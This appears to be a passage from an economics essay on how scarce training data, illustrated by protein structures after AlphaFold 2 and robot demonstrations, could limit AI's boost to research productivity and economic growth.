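Since the 1990s, structural biologists have had to deposit their structures in the PDB to publish papers about them. This rule helped make AlphaFold 2 possible, but it also means a laboratory can't charge developers for its contribution to their models. The laboratory gets a publication and perhaps a grant, which may not match the structure's value as training data.

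Mohnen and Gans build this gap into a model of how laboratories choose experiments. They argue that the gap matters most for proteins unlike any whose structures biologists have solved. Solving the structure of such a protein could extend the range of later AI systems, but the experiment is difficult and the result may have only modest immediate use. They suggest that research consortia, targeted grants or prizes could reward this work.

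The CES formula gives a rough idea of how much worthwhile data could go uncollected. Suppose laboratories receive only a tenth of the value of their data, hold compute fixed, and stop collecting when the value they receive from more data no longer covers its cost. They would collect 18% of the worthwhile amount at σ = 0.74, and 32% at σ = 0.5. The shortfall is smaller at the lower σ because the value of data rises more steeply as it becomes scarce, which partly offsets the laboratories' small share of that value. But a shortfall of a given size does more damage when σ is low.

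Private ownership lets a company profit from its measurements, but if the company keeps them secret, other developers have less data to train on. Privacy rules and the need for consent can likewise stop hospitals from pooling the medical records they already hold. A field can therefore have a lot of data in total while every developer in it is data-limited, and more sensors wouldn't help.

### Where investment has worked

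Protein sequences are the best evidence for the reply by Besiroglu and colleagues, who expected faster instruments to end data shortages by making each measurement cheaper. New DNA-sequencing machines in the mid-2000s ended one such shortage by sharply reducing the cost of reading genes, and therefore of the protein sequences that AlphaFold 2 relies on.

Better instruments have also helped biologists determine protein structures, but less dramatically. X-ray crystallography requires a protein to form crystals, which many large proteins and proteins in cell membranes don't readily do. Cryo-electron microscopy avoids this step by freezing many copies of the protein and combining their images. After major improvements in the 2010s, it accounted for 30% of the deposits that Mohnen and Gans studied from 2017 to 2025. It gave biologists access to proteins they could hardly study before, but the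 equipment costs millions of dollars, and determining a structure is still expensive.

Simulation worked much less well. A computer could in principle calculate how a protein folds from the laws of physics and produce as many training examples as a developer wanted, but a chain of 100 residues can take more than 10¹⁰⁰ shapes, and no available scoring rule could reliably pick the right shape from wrong ones that looked almost as good. Before AlphaFold 2, methods that worked without a known related structure were unreliable and limited to small proteins. A simulator can turn compute into data only if it is accurate enough and doesn't need too much compute per example, and a field that already had such a simulator would have less need for a neural network.

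Investment is more likely to relieve a data shortage in robotics than in structural biology. The internet has few recordings of the exact movements a robot should make, so developers often have people guide robots through tasks while the robots record camera images and movements. This is slow but easy to do in parallel. If each demonstration takes two minutes, a hundred robots can record 24,000 in an eight-hour day, and another hundred would double that. A company can also keep the recordings for itself, which gives it a reason to pay for them. Simulators can add more practice, though they are less reliable for soft objects and for contact between surfaces.

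The number of demonstrations can still overstate how much unique data a robotics company has. Thousands of recordings from one kitchen may teach a robot little about other kitchens, just as many near-copies of a protein add little to the PDB. To get more unique data, the company has to pay for new places and objects as well as more hours of recording. But it can buy that variety directly, whereas a structural biologist may work on an unusual protein for years without getting a structure.

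### What biologists measured after AlphaFold 2

AI can also change the supply of data by changing which experiments scientists find worthwhile. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and its first large set of predicted protein structures in July 2021. If a prediction is good enough, a laboratory may see no reason to determine that protein's structure by experiment. But a prediction can also make an experiment easier, for example by giving the laboratory a starting model for interpreting its X-ray data.

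Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed after the release. They counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicate deposits and structures from the Covid-19 virus. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used experimental data collected after July 2021, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

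Scientists did use the predictions. Among X-ray structures with no similar protein in the archive, the share solved by starting from an existing model rose 21 percentage points, from just under 50%. The predictions made this step of the work easier, but the rate of deposits stayed about the same. A likely reason is that producing and crystallising proteins limits output more than interpreting the data does.

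Biologists also didn't turn to the proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly, where new measurements might be most useful for training. The average confidence of its predictions for newly solved proteins fell by only about one point on a 100-point scale, against a standard deviation of more than ten. Hill and Stein suggest that experts may prefer to continue the work they trained for, but also point out that experiments can answer questions that predictions can't, such as what shape a protein takes when a drug binds to it.

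To look more closely at which proteins laboratories chose, Mohnen and Gans linked 530,495 proteins to their experimental structures and measured the share of each protein that AlphaFold 2 predicts with reasonable confidence. They tested whether deposits after 2021 rose more for proteins with good predictions than for those with poor ones. The comparison controls for permanent differences between proteins, trends common to all of them, and the effects of seven characteristics, such as length and earlier research attention, on deposits after the release.

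| Type of deposit | Estimated effect of a fully confident prediction, compared with none |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins already in the archive | +64% |
| New shapes of known proteins | +41% |
| Structures with biologically relevant partner molecules | +22% |
| First structure in a group of similar sequences | −49% |
| Structures with a new fold | −62% |

The table is consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total. The 41% is a difference between well-predicted and badly predicted proteins, so it doesn't measure the change in the total. It also compares two extremes, and few proteins have no confident prediction, because the average coverage is 87%. The estimated difference between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins is 14% for all structures and 21% for further structures of known proteins.

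Before the release, an unsolved protein had about a 0.2% chance per year of getting its first structure, and full coverage is estimated to lower that chance by 31%. This estimate calls for more caution, because Mohnen and Gans also found a fall when they ran the same test with a pretend release in 2016. Laboratories were already running out of easy targets, and AlphaFold 2 may have reinforced that trend. The same trend could explain part of the fall in new folds.

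Some of this shift supplies data on alternative shapes and partner molecules, where AlphaFold 2 is weak. But the estimates also imply less new variety in folds, and that variety mattered in OpenFold's experiments. So the archive can grow quickly without quickly adding the data that would help a model with unfamiliar proteins.

Hill and Stein's other results are more encouraging, because they suggest that predictions drew scientists to neglected proteins. They compared proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2 with those that didn't, 546,646 in all, and left out papers that reported structures. Other basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, with larger effects towards the end of the period. They found no similar rise in early drug research, though that estimate is noisy. However, papers about what a protein does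 can't replace measured structures as training data for structure-prediction models.

The case also complicates the idea that economic importance attracts data. Biologists invest in important proteins, which is one reason the archive covers proteins so unevenly. The 2022 paper cites evidence that AI is spreading quickly in data-rich sectors such as investment management, and that computer-vision firms with more data innovate more. Developers may respond to a shortage by working on problems that already have data and leaving the others for later.

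### What a lasting shortage would do to the growth forecast

The 2022 paper's forecast depends on how strongly research output responds to compute relative to researchers' skill. In its pooled regressions, the coefficients are 0.145 for compute and 0.278 for skill, or 0.176 and 0.298 when a time trend is included. Dividing the compute coefficient by the sum of the two gives the share of spending that competitive research organisations would devote to computing, which is 34% without the time trend and 37% with it. Across all the paper's models, the share ranges from 29% to 44%. In American science and engineering today, equipment and software mostly take 3% to 20% of research spending.

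Suppose that scarce data halves the compute coefficient but doesn't change the skill coefficient. The table uses the paper's growth formula with the same values of γ and θ as before, and with β set to match the implied spending share. The paper doesn't state its rate of population growth, but 1% a year reproduces its forecast.

| Compute coefficient | Skill coefficient | Implied share of spending on compute | Productivity growth per year |
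|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.278 | 34% | 2.1% |
| 0.0725 (halved) | 0.278 | 21% | 1.3% |
| 0.176 | 0.298 | 37% | 2.4% |
| 0.088 (halved) | 0.298 | 23% | 1.4% |

The paper claims that widespread deep learning would raise growth to between 1.7 and 2 times the American average of 1.2% a year. Halving the compute coefficient removes nearly all of that gain. The assumed rate of population growth doesn't affect this comparison much, because the formula multiplies everything by it. The halving is more than three times the standard error of the 0.145 estimate, so the regression's uncertainty doesn't already cover it.

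If scarce data halved the coefficient in only half of all research, growth would fall to about 1.6% in the first case. This calculation crudely treats the economy as if it had a single average β, but it shows that some acceleration would remain if data shortages affected only part of science.

If compute and data start with equal shares in the CES model, the compute elasticity halves when the ratio of compute to data rises threefold at σ = 0.5, or about 23-fold at σ = 0.74. If compute doubles about every 9 months, as in the image classifiers, and data grows by 10% a year, which is Hill and Stein's figure for all deposits in the PDB, the elasticity would halve in about 15 months at σ = 0.5 and in under 4 years at σ = 0.74. Compute can't grow at that pace forever, but a few years of such growth would be enough to outrun the supply of data.

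In the paper's long-run model, the capital stock grows only about 3% a year when productivity grows by 2.1%, so data that grew by 10% a year would easily keep up. This comparison is more favourable because the model measures capital in units of economic output, whereas the regressions count computing operations. As chips improve, the same amount of capital performs more operations each year. The paper's second reply is therefore much stronger for a distant future in which computing has stopped getting cheaper than for the next decade or two.

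A temporary shortage could also have a lasting effect on productivity. If productivity grew by 1.3% a year instead of 2.1% for 20 years before investment fully ended the shortage, it would end up about 15% lower than it would have been. The growth formula describes a long-run average, so this is only a rough guide to a 20-year period. The loss would remain after growth recovered, unless the economy later grew faster than 2.1% for long enough to catch up.
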